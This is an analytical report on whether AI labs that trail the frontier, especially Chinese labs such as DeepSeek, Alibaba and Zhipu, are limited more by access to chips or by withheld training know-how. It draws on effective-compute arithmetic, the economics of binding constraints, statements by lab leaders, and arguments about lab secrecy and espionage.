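# Chips or Know-How: What Holds Back AI Labs That Trail the Leaders

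## Follower labs, chips and withheld knowledge: the terms of the question

Frontier labs are the developers whose best artificial intelligence (AI) models are the most capable in the world or close to it. In late 2026 they are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Follower labs, which train their own large models but trail the frontier labs, include the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai, as well as firms in the United States and Europe.

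People disagree about why follower labs trail the leaders. One camp, which includes DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, holds that followers are short of chips and already know, or can soon work out, nearly everything that matters about building a frontier model. On this view, a follower with the leaders' hardware would catch up, and learning the leaders' methods would help it little. The other camp holds that frontier labs withhold methods that would save followers years of work, so a follower with as many chips as a frontier lab would get less out of them and still trail.

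The answer matters for policy because governments can restrict chip sales and labs can restrict what they publish. How much either measure slows a follower depends on what that follower lacks.

### What it takes to match a frontier model

AI labs use compute, the processing that AI chips do, first for experiments and then for the final training run, which produces the model they release. After the release, they also need compute to serve users.

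Most public attention goes to final training runs, which account for a small part of R&D compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much three companies spent on the final runs of released models. These runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. They took 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million, each over a twelve-month period ending in 2025. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is very uncertain; without that model, the share falls to about 12%. Because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, they probably account for a smaller share of the computation performed than of the spending.

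The rest of the money pays for trials at various scales, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Much of this spending buys knowledge of what works. A follower that gets the same knowledge more cheaply, from a paper, a rumour or a close study of a rival's model, can avoid some of it. Denain and Wu therefore expect followers to put a larger share of their compute into final runs than frontier labs do. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle whether it is correct.

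Labs use the same chips to serve users as to do research. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic still uses most of its compute for research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. Followers with few paying users need much less compute for serving. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on serving, according to Epoch AI.

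Besides compute, a lab needs know-how, the knowledge of how to turn compute into capability. This includes the model's architecture (how its network is laid out), the training recipe, ways of choosing and making data, and the engineering that keeps thousands of chips busy. For example, in the January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, credits the low cost of DeepSeek's December 2024 model, V3, mostly to engineering, including better use of "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes any given piece of text.

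*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) distinguishes progress shared across the field, efficiency specific to one developer, and the quirks of a single model. Withheld knowledge, the know-how that a frontier lab has and does not publish, is part of developer-specific efficiency. The paper defines that efficiency to include not only secret methods but also good datasets, skilled engineering and the use of stronger models as teachers.

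Data and people are hard to separate from know-how. A lab can collect text from the web, pay specialists to write problems and solutions, or train on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation). Much engineering practice is known only to staff who have run large training jobs, and a rival can hire them.

### Closed methods and restricted chips

Until about 2022, the leading labs described their main methods in public papers. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the make-up of its training data, and in 2022 DeepMind published its findings on how best to divide compute between a larger model and more data. But when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method out of the technical report, citing competition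 and safety. Google and Anthropic have since disclosed similarly little about how they made their leading models. The frontier labs still publish some research, and several followers, including DeepSeek, describe their models in detail, so shared know-how keeps growing.

Chips became harder to get at about the same time, but only for some labs. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it also restricts the equipment for making them. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese developers still relied mainly on chips from the American company Nvidia in mid-2025; Chinese factories could not make enough substitutes, and the software for those substitutes was less mature. Follower labs in France or California face no such restrictions and can buy as many chips as they can afford.

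### One unit for chips and know-how

To ask whether a lab is shorter of chips or of know-how, one has to measure both on the same scale. The usual device is effective compute:

E = A × C

Here C is the physical compute a lab uses, A is the efficiency of its methods relative to some baseline, and E is the compute that would give the same result with the baseline methods. Algorithmic progress is a rise in A.

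Suppose a lab trains a model on 10,000 chips for 60 days. C is then 600,000 chip-days, and with baseline methods A is 1, so E is also 600,000 chip-days. If the lab finds a recipe that reaches the same capability in 300,000 chip-days, A rises to 2. Using the new recipe on all its chips for the full 60 days gives an E of 1,200,000 chip-days, the same as it would get by keeping the old recipe and buying 10,000 more chips.

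The compute multiplier of a piece of know-how is the factor of extra compute that would have the same effect, so the recipe in this example has a multiplier of 2. In Amodei's illustration, a multiplier of 2 means that a score on coding tasks that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million. He says every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and once in a while about 10. If the improvements do not overlap, their effects multiply, so four multipliers of 1.2 are together worth slightly more than one of 2.

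Shortfalls multiply in the same way. If a follower has a quarter of a frontier lab's compute and its methods are half as efficient, it has one eighth of the frontier lab's effective compute. Chips account for a factor of four in that gap and know-how for a factor of two.

A multiplier can also be converted into time, which helps in assessing claims that a secret is "worth years", but the result depends on how fast methods improve. If they improve by a factor of g each year, a multiplier of m equals ln m ÷ ln g years of progress. Amodei gives two values for g: about 1.68, from a paper his team published in 2020, and a guess of about 4 for early 2025. The guess seems to include gains from better hardware, so it may overstate the pace of methods alone. A multiplier of 2 equals about 16 months of progress at the slower pace and 6 months at the faster. Two years of withheld know-how would equal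 a multiplier of about 2.8 at the slower pace and 16 at the faster.

The formula's single value of A for a whole lab is a rough average, because a method may help a small model more than a large one, or help with mathematics but not conversation. Amodei acknowledges the same limitation in the scaling curves behind his own estimates. A more serious problem is that labs raise A largely by running experiments, which use up C, so a shortage of chips can appear a year later as a shortage of know-how.

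### Binding constraints and their signs

Follower labs would like more of every input, so the useful question is which shortage holds them back most. Development economists have an established way of asking this about poor countries. They look for the binding constraint, which is the shortage whose easing would do most for growth. For a lab, it is the shortage whose easing would do most for its progress. Economists measure a constraint by its shadow price, which OPM's *Why do we need diagnostics?* defines as the change in the objective that follows from a change in the scarce input. In money terms, the shadow price is what a lab would pay for one more unit of that input.

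A lab might have enough chips to run 100 experiments a month but only enough researchers to design and interpret 60. More chips would stand idle, so their shadow price is zero, while another capable researcher would be very valuable. If the lab hires enough people for 120 experiments, chips become the limit and further hiring adds nothing. In practice, chips and know-how can usually substitute for each other to some extent. Under E = A × C, they always can, so neither shadow price falls to zero and the question is which is higher.

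Analysts cannot observe a shadow price directly, so they look for symptoms instead. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) systematised this method. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American foreign-aid agency, uses four tests from the method to choose projects and describes them in its *Constraints Analysis*. The table restates them for AI labs.

| Sign of a binding constraint | If chips bind | If know-how binds |
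|---|---|---|
| A high price for the scarce thing | Labs pay well above the normal price for chips | Labs pay very high salaries to people who have worked at frontier labs |
| Costly or risky efforts to get round the shortage | Labs smuggle chips or rent them abroad | Labs distil rivals' models or reverse-engineer their methods |
| Better results when the shortage eases | Models improve soon after a lab gets more chips | Models improve soon after a method becomes public |
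| Success among those who need little of it | Labs that specialise in small, cheap models do best | Labs whose products need only published methods do best |

Economists call the last of these the test of camels and hippos: in a place without water, camels thrive and hippos do not.

Prices can be misleading measures of scarcity. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, point out that where lenders ration credit or a law caps interest rates, the posted rate does not reflect how scarce money is. Similarly, the list price of a chip that export controls bar a Chinese lab from buying does not measure what the lab would pay for it. Know-how hardly has a posted price. When a researcher moves between labs, the salary pays for talent as well as for whatever that person knows about the old employer's methods.

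Having little of something is also weak evidence that it is the main constraint, because low supply holds back output only where demand is strong. In MCC's example, a country may have little lending because bad roads leave people with nothing worth borrowing for. Santos and Hani give the example of Chiapas, the poorest state in Mexico. Workers there had on average 2.2 fewer years of schooling than other Mexicans in 2010, but they also earned about 36% less than workers elsewhere with the same schooling, experience, sex and ethnic origin. If skill were what employers in Chiapas lacked most, one would expect them to pay more for it. Likewise, a lab may have few chips because it lacks the money, customers or methods to use more.

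Proof that a lab is short of chips does not show that it has plenty of know-how. Santos and Hani insist that a factor binds only if it is scarcer than the factors it must work with, so an analyst must examine all of them before calling any one binding. MCC's country studies usually identify two or three binding constraints.

### Why the constraint can differ and move

The arithmetic of effective compute suggests that two labs could give opposite answers about whether chips or know-how holds them back, and both be right. A method that doubles effective compute gives a lab with 100,000 chips the equivalent of 100,000 more, but gives a lab with 5,000 chips the equivalent of only 5,000 more. An extra chip adds twice as much effective compute at a lab whose methods are twice as efficient. So a lab with many chips and inefficient methods has the most to gain from know-how, and a lab with few chips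 and efficient methods has the most to gain from chips.

Whether chips or know-how matters more also depends on the lab's goal. Mertens and colleagues find that compute accounts for most of the performance of the best models, while methods matter much more when the goal is to reach a fixed, lower level of performance with little compute.

The constraint also changes over time. In *Getting Out of the Rut*, which discusses the World Bank's experience, Leipziger and Zagha advise governments to tackle the one or two most binding constraints "as they emerge over time", since relieving one exposes another. Something similar happens in AI when a new kind of training appears. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that labs had begun to use reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to make models reason step by step. Raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains, so any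 lab that had a strong base model and knew what to do could produce a good reasoning model. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to end as the leaders raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. Knowing a method matters more than owning chips while the method is that cheap to apply, but chips regain importance as the cost of using it at the frontier rises.

A follower can run short of chips through no fault of its own because the leaders are growing so fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year and Anthropic's at fourfold. A follower that starts the year with half of Anthropic's compute budget and doubles its own ends the year with a quarter of Anthropic's, even if its methods have kept pace.

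## What Chinese lab leaders say limits them

The people who run follower labs know best which experiments they lacked the resources to run. The most quoted of them, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, seldom speaks in public. The two long records of his views, an interview from July 2024 and a leaked talk to investors from May 2026, are not fully consistent.

### Liang's interview of July 2024

Liang spoke to Waves, a sub-brand of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, two months after DeepSeek's V2 model had set off a price war among Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is an annotated English translation of the interview. At the time, DeepSeek was funded by Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had a stock of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Liang said DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise funds. He said the problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, and had never been money.

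Earlier in the same interview, Liang estimated how far Chinese methods trailed the best in the world. The interviewer had asked why DeepSeek designed its own architecture when most Chinese companies copied Llama, Meta's open model. Liang answered in part that Llama was about two generations behind the frontier in efficiency. He then guessed that the best Chinese labs needed twice the compute for the same result because their model structure and training dynamics were weaker. They might also need twice the data, and twice the compute to process it, because their models learned less from each piece of text. Together, the two gaps would mean four times the compute.

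In terms of effective compute, this is an estimate of A. If Liang was right, a Chinese lab with as many chips as a frontier lab would have had a quarter of the frontier lab's effective compute, a gap of one to nearly three years at the two rates of progress Amodei gives. Liang therefore named chips as the problem and described a large shortfall in know-how in the same interview. The two statements are compatible, since a lab that needs four times the compute for a given result runs out of chips sooner. But the full interview supports the "chips only" view less than the line about shipment bans does when quoted alone.

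Liang also told Waves that there are no secrets in technology, though replication takes time and money. He said a rival could in theory easily copy Nvidia's graphics cards, for example, but would have to build a team from scratch and catch up with the next generation too, so Nvidia's lead stays wide. He thought that keeping models closed gave only temporary protection and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. The other camp could accept most of this, because it claims that withholding knowledge delays followers for a long time.

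When asked whether only rich companies could afford original research, Liang pointed to the profits of ByteDance and Tencent. He said Chinese companies had enough capital but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people for innovation. He argued that more investment did not mean more innovation, or the big firms would already have a monopoly on it. DeepSeek's main innovation at the time was multi-head latent attention, a design that cut the memory a model needs to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. A young researcher thought of it after reviewing how such designs had evolved, and a team then spent months making it work.

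### What Liang told investors in 2026

In the spring of 2026 DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time. The round totaled more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself. He answered investors' questions in an online meeting that lasted about four hours. It took place in May, and a transcript leaked on 23 July, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026).

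Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reported on the meeting's minutes, which the news outlet Yicai had seen. In them, Liang attributes the biggest gap with the United States to resources, and all visible differences in talent, model capability and applications to differences in compute. He mentions the restrictions on buying advanced chips, but also says that China invests less in AI and that salaries are a fairly small part of what AI costs. He says DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders and has achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute. It hopes to cut the lag to three to six months.

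A lab that trails by a year or more is matching results that the leaders got earlier with older methods. Everyone's methods have improved since, so the one-twentieth figure doesn't prove that DeepSeek's methods are twenty times as efficient as the leaders'.

Money had become a problem for DeepSeek by 2026, although Liang had said in 2024 that it never was. He told investors that the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters (the part of the network that works on any one piece of text), while the most advanced Chinese models have tens of billions. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model with 800 billion active parameters even if it spent all its new funding on compute. "Compute" in Liang's later testimony therefore covers both a shortage of the chips that export controls keep out of China and a shortage of money to buy chips. Lifting the controls would end only the first shortage.

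Liang also described limits other than chips at the same meeting, according to a selection of questions and answers published in The Low Down (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works. One investor asked whether DeepSeek would spend more on post-training, the stage in which a lab refines a model already trained on a mass of text. Liang replied that the gap there was mainly in high-quality data annotation, and that the bottleneck was time. OpenAI and Anthropic had started earlier, with more capital and more chips, while Chinese labs had worked on it seriously for only about half a year. He said DeepSeek already had enough money to expand as fast as possible, and that neither money nor chips limited its pace. He expected Chinese labs to have the problem fairly well under control within a year.

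In another answer he contradicted himself about money, saying that DeepSeek could not pay for annotation on the American scale because high-end annotation costs as much in China as in the United States. About half of the company's core researchers were labelling data themselves. He did not cite a lack of chips as a limit on annotation in either answer.

It is harder to say why Chinese labs began so late. They may have had no chips or capital to spare for a costly new stage of training, or they may not have known how much expert annotation mattered, because the labs that had found out kept quiet about it. In the second case, part of what Liang calls time is the result of other labs withholding what they knew.

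He said something similar about continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its training ends, which he considers the most important open problem. Nobody has a method that works. He told investors that exploratory research on it uses very few chips but needs ideas, preferably from many people who keep the problem in mind. He compared this search for an idea to a lucky dip. But the history of multi-head latent attention suggests that a team uses much of its resources later, when it has to make the idea work in a large model.

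Liang also told investors that China's resources are spread thin because far too many Chinese companies are building foundation models, compared with perhaps three in the United States. Mergers or failures would leave each surviving lab with more chips even if China imported none.

### How far to trust the transcript

Neither DeepSeek nor Liang has confirmed the leaked text. It comes from a software transcript of a recording, and most English readers know it only in translation. The China newsletter Sinocism (2026) carries a version that a Chinese publisher compiled from more than three hours of talk and lightly edited. Anthropic's model Claude translated that version, and Sinocism edited the translation. Mistakes are easy to find. One question in The Low Down's version gives the name of DeepSeek's training software as both "MILES" and "MIS". The English version on 36Kr gets some sums of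 money wrong by a factor of ten, as a comparison with Sinocism's bilingual text shows.

The reports also differ on the length of the lag. The circulated transcript gives one to two years, Yicai's minutes give 12 to 18 months, and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI by up to 18 months*, gives six to 18 months. The low end of Li's range is half of Yicai's, a large difference for any calculation that uses the lag. All the reports include the claim that compute is the main gap.

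Other reporting makes it likely that the recording is genuine. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, wrote that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. But people familiar with the matter told them that DeepSeek had suspended its next funding round, in part because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cites two sources of its own, who said Liang told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter. He is also optimistic about Huawei in the leaked text.

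### The AGI-Next summit

Liang's rivals had discussed the same question publicly a few months earlier at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing. Tsinghua University and Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, held it on 10 January 2026. DeepSeek did not attend. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an abridged translation of the proceedings, and Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) includes some panel exchanges that ChinaTalk left out.

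Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, argued most plainly that chips were the limit. When the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, Lin said 20%, and called even that very optimistic. He said American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's. OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into research for the next generation of models, he said, while Alibaba used the vast majority of its compute to deliver to customers.

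Lin had given an example of how scarcity affects research in his talk earlier that day. Qwen's popular small models originated with an internal 1.8-billion-parameter model, which the team built because it lacked the resources to run every experiment on a 7-billion-parameter one. A lab in that position has to experiment on smaller models and hope that the results hold at full size.

Part of Lin's problem, however, is how Alibaba divides its chips. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, and Qwen's researchers compete with its customers for chips. Epoch AI's figures show that Zhipu had the opposite balance in early 2025. More chips would help Qwen's researchers only if the cloud business did not take them.

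Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, warned the audience not to take comfort in the success of Chinese open models. He said the gap with the United States might still be widening, because most American models are closed. (In Geopolitechs' milder wording, the gap may not have narrowed.) On the panel, he acknowledged that China trailed in research, especially in corporate AI labs. He said that scaling up brings gains but is the dumbest way to get them, and that labs should measure how much intelligence they gain per unit of investment.

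Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, disagreed with Lin and called the odds quite high. He listed obstacles that included lithography (printing circuits onto chips), the software that goes with the chips, and a weak Chinese market for business software. But he thought that what he called subjective factors mattered more, because too few people in China were willing to bet on an unproven approach. Once someone had shown that a thing could be done, as with pre-training, Chinese teams were confident of working it out within months, and they could then improve on it with very few chips. He also thought much of the difference in understanding came from Chinese labs starting in 2023, a year after OpenAI.

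If Yao is right, a frontier lab helps its followers most by showing that something is possible, which it does with every release. Hiding the method would then delay a competent follower by months, rather than the years that others estimate. Yao was the only speaker on the panel who had worked inside a frontier lab.

Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot AI, did not join the panel but gave a talk on efficiency. He said Moonshot had doubled what its model learned from each token, or fragment of text, by using an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) called Muon. He also said a newer architecture ran six to ten times faster than the standard one. That doubling equals the entire data-efficiency gap Liang estimated in 2024. Trailing labs can evidently find gains of that size themselves, although the frontier labs will have found others in the meantime.

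Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) summarized the event as a warning that China had only a slim chance of catching up. That describes Lin's view fairly but leaves out Yao's.

### Later statements, and less worried voices

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, describes compute scarcity in Chinese labs as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The labs still wanted better chips, but they had reorganised their work around the shortage. One drawback was that engineers had to spend time adapting models to Chinese hardware when they could have been improving the models, so a shortage of chips can also tie up know-how.

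The tone was sharper by late November. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported on new American rules that will curb Chinese companies' access to advanced chips and to data centres abroad. Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. Listed companies do not give such warnings lightly. But expansion covers more than research, so the warnings are better evidence about their business as a whole than about what holds back their models.

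A few Chinese executives have played the problem down. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, described China's lack of advanced chip production to President Xi Jinping as a past worry. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites this as a sign of renewed optimism, though Ren's company makes the chips meant to fill that gap, so he had an interest in sounding confident. Liang, who was at the same meeting, also speaks well of Huawei in the Yicai minutes. He says its newest cluster is comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price, and that the main constraint is how many Huawei can produce. But practitioners in Shanghai told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best. Both assessments may be right, because Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking thousands of them into one system.

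None of these people says more chips would be useless. Yao comes closest to saying that something else matters more, but his list also includes lithography.

### What the speakers had to gain

Semafor reported that one analyst suspected the speakers at AGI-Next of lobbying Beijing, which was then deciding whether to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chip. The transcript partly supports this. Tang suggested that the government might help give researchers more room for innovation, and the moderator closed the panel with an appeal for more compute for the young. But such lobbying is evidence of a shortage, because the companies wanted permission to spend their own money on foreign chips, and a lab with enough chips would have had little reason to ask.

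Liang was speaking to potential investors in May 2026. Investors can help close a gap in compute, but a gap in knowledge would have been harder to sell to them. His forecast that the annotation problem would be under control within a year was also convenient. But if he had only wanted to please them, he probably would not have said that their 50 billion yuan could not pay for one model on the American scale or, as ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports, that DeepSeek can get "some noncompliant chips".

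The incentives are less clear when the audience is Washington. A Chinese executive who says that the controls hurt gives supporters of the controls an argument, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) cites Liang's complaint about the chip embargo to argue for stricter ones. An executive who wanted the controls lifted might do better to say that they had failed. Yet several people at Chinese labs told Graylin that the restrictions undermine safety by leaving less compute for testing, an argument that works only if the shortage is real.

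Chinese lab leaders are more believable when they say they are behind than when they explain why. Admitting a lag can hurt a company with investors, which makes the admission more credible. DeepSeek's funding round stopped after Liang's words became public, and only days after his company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, Tang said that the gap might be widening. But once a lab's head has admitted to being behind, a shortage of chips is the least embarrassing explanation available, because it puts the blame on the American government rather than on the lab's own researchers.

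The remarks that blame the labs themselves deserve extra weight, because they would hardly please investors or ministers. Liang said in 2024 that Chinese methods needed four times the compute for the same results, and that Chinese companies did not know how to organise talent. Tang conceded a gap in research, and Yao conceded a lack of nerve.

The agreement among Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek also makes their claims somewhat more credible, because they compete with one another and have quite different businesses. But they are subject to the same export controls and would all benefit from easier access to chips, so their statements are not independent.

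### What a follower cannot see

A more basic problem is that even honest lab leaders cannot fully know what their labs lack. The head of a lab knows how many chips it has and how long researchers wait for them, but not how many methods nobody there has heard of. Tang in effect conceded this when he warned about closed American models, since someone who cannot look inside the best models cannot be sure how far ahead they are, let alone why. Liang's fourfold estimate has the same weakness, because he was comparing Chinese methods with those of labs that had stopped describing theirs.

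A trailing lab can see what frontier models do and what they cost to use. If a rival's model were much better than its compute would explain, that would suggest a hidden method. But frontier labs also keep their compute largely secret, so a trailing lab may not be able to tell whether a rival has better methods or more chips.

Yao is a partial exception because he saw OpenAI's methods from the inside. But what he learned there goes out of date quickly, and his confidence that Chinese teams can rebuild almost anything in months serves his new employer's interests.

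So the lab leaders' statements are good evidence that Chinese labs are short of chips, but they don't reliably show that the labs have plenty of know-how. The statements alone aren't enough to establish whether chips or know-how is the binding constraint.

### Whether a talent gap can be a compute gap

Liang's most ambitious claim is that differences in compute cause differences in talent. Because this is a causal claim, evidence beyond his own statements can support or weaken it.

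This could be true in two ways. Good researchers may go to labs with many chips because they can try their ideas there. Researchers may also become good by running many large experiments, which only a lab with many chips can offer. Liang's remark that salaries are a small part of AI spending fits the first explanation, because a company that could pay for a frontier lab's chips could easily pay for its people. Tang's account of Chinese universities fits both. He said professors could hardly work on large models when industry had 10,000 chips for every one at a university, but many have begun since the ratio fell to perhaps ten to one.

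Talent could also be the cause of a lab's chip supply. Talented researchers build a good model, the model attracts customers and investors, and the lab spends their money on chips. Labs with more compute would then have more talent even if chips had no effect on talent. Separating the two explanations requires cases where a lab's supply of chips changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its staff.

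Export controls provide such cases because they cut the supply to strong and weak Chinese labs alike. DeepSeek may be another case. According to Yicai, it had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips at the time of the meeting, most of them delivered in the previous two months. If a lack of compute is the root cause, both DeepSeek's methods and the size of its models should move closer to the frontier over the following year or two. Labs outside China that can buy as many chips as they can afford offer a simpler test. On Liang's theory, a lab that has had plenty of chips for years should also have attracted the talent. If such a lab still trails, something other than compute is holding it back.

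Liang supplied some evidence against the strongest form of the claim. He said in 2024 that the team behind V2 included nobody who had returned from abroad and consisted mostly of recent graduates and doctoral students. Yet it produced an architecture that made its models much cheaper to run than those of far richer Chinese companies. If compute determined talent, ByteDance or Alibaba should have developed such an architecture first. His theory may still explain most of the gap between Chinese and American labs, where the difference in compute is much larger than among Chinese companies.

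## The argument that secrecy costs followers years

The best-known arguments for the value of withheld knowledge come from people who have worked inside frontier labs, because follower labs cannot see what they are missing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had left OpenAI that spring, made the fullest one in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*. This series of essays is about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the mental work people do. He wrote it to alarm the American government and the labs into tightening security, and his reasoning about know-how takes up only about a page.

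### Aschenbrenner's case

He starts by estimating that better methods raise training efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, and that growth in compute contributes about as much. He then adds gains from "unhobbling," meaning changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has, such as letting it reason before it answers.

Aschenbrenner then argues that followers will stop getting these improvements. While labs still published, any company with enough money could build a fairly good model from public information, and several did. By 2024 nearly all frontier progress happened inside labs that had stopped publishing. He therefore expects the gaps between labs and between countries to widen, and closed models to pull ahead of open ones.

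The gap would also grow over time. At half an order of magnitude a year, it would reach a factor of 10 in two years and 100 in four, and Aschenbrenner thought AGI might be three or four years away. He concluded that if American labs kept their secrets until then, the advantage could be worth 10 to 100 times more compute. He guessed that export controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs perhaps threefold. He complained that the United States was willing to cost its investors hundreds of billions of dollars for that increase while letting methods worth just as much leak out.

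The argument holds only if the withheld methods are worth that much and the labs can keep them secret. Aschenbrenner believed that the labs were failing to do so in 2024. Thousands of people had access to important secrets, with hardly any background checks, and researchers talked at parties. He predicted that key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. Someone can accept his view of the secrets' value and still think that no lab can keep them for long.

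### What withheld methods are worth

Aschenbrenner turns a rate of progress, half an order of magnitude a year, into a gap between labs by assuming that the follower makes no progress. That happens only if the follower learns none of the new methods and finds none of its own. Followers do find their own, as DeepSeek did with multi-head latent attention. Suppose a follower cut off from the leaders improves its methods half as fast as they do, by a quarter of an order of magnitude a year. After four years, the leader's methods are 100 times as efficient as they were and the follower's are 10 times as efficient, so the gap is tenfold rather than hundredfold.

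Estimates of the overall rate of algorithmic progress cannot show how much of that progress is secret. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, for instance, compares the date, scale and performance of 231 models to estimate how fast the whole field improves, but it does not record which labs knew which techniques.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much public know-how has advanced on its own. They took an open model recipe and a public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of the two. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains hardly interact, so together they cut the compute needed about 44-fold over six years, or slightly more than a quarter of an order of magnitude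 a year. A follower advancing at that pace with only public methods would improve about half as fast as Aschenbrenner's leaders.

However, the experiment's largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations, a millionth or less of what a frontier model takes, and its test questions were fairly easy. Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for big models. They also think better model designs have been valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a test on small models cannot detect.

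Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design gives a multiplier of only 1.1 in a small run but 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If many frontier methods are like this, the secrets are worth much less to a follower than to the lab that holds them, because the follower cannot afford runs large enough to benefit from them. A small lab would also struggle to discover such methods, since its own tests would show almost no benefit, so its lack of know-how would result from its lack of chips.

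Aschenbrenner's comparison with export controls is uneven too, because it sets a gap in know-how that might build up over two to four years against the effect of the controls in 2024. On his own figures, compute grows about as fast as methods improve, so a follower whose chip supply stopped growing would fall 10 to 100 times behind in compute over the same period. A threefold price also understates the handicap of a lab that cannot buy all the chips it could pay for. In January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba guessed that American compute was 10 to 100 times China's, the same range Aschenbrenner had given for secrets, although export controls cause only part of the gap in compute.

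Aschenbrenner treated chips as the lesser problem partly because he thought China might well build more data centres and power capacity than the United States. At the end of 2026, Chinese labs are still short of chips.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025 that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. The figure could mean two things. If $100 million is what a frontier lab saves by using the method, it is only 2% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, and the same percentage would save MiniMax less than $3 million a year. If it is what the experiments behind the discovery cost, MiniMax would have to spend most of a year's research compute to repeat them, so learning the result would be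 worth far more to it. A few dozen secrets of the second kind could easily put a small lab years behind.

### Whether labs can keep their secrets

A secret that fits in a few lines of code is also easy to steal, or to remember and repeat. According to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*, Amodei made the remark while asking for government help against espionage, and he assumes spies have already obtained some sensitive information. His comments are therefore evidence that secrets leak, as well as that they are valuable.

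American officials and analysts share the worry. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that the White House has accused China of stealing AI technology on an industrial scale and plans to warn companies of threats and help them coordinate their defences. Tromblay (2025), in a study of Chinese economic espionage across American industry, calls insiders the most damaging route. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whose arrest Aschenbrenner had cited as a warning. But the trade secrets concerned Google's AI chips, and the case's importance for training methods is unclear.

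Aschenbrenner thinks labs could keep secrets much better. He argues that perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and that a lab could vet and monitor them. He points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an hour's conversation could give it all away. But unlike trading firms, AI labs sell products that show rivals what their methods can do, and rivals can study the products' answers or train on them. Trading firms also commonly hold departing staff to non-compete agreements, which California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce.

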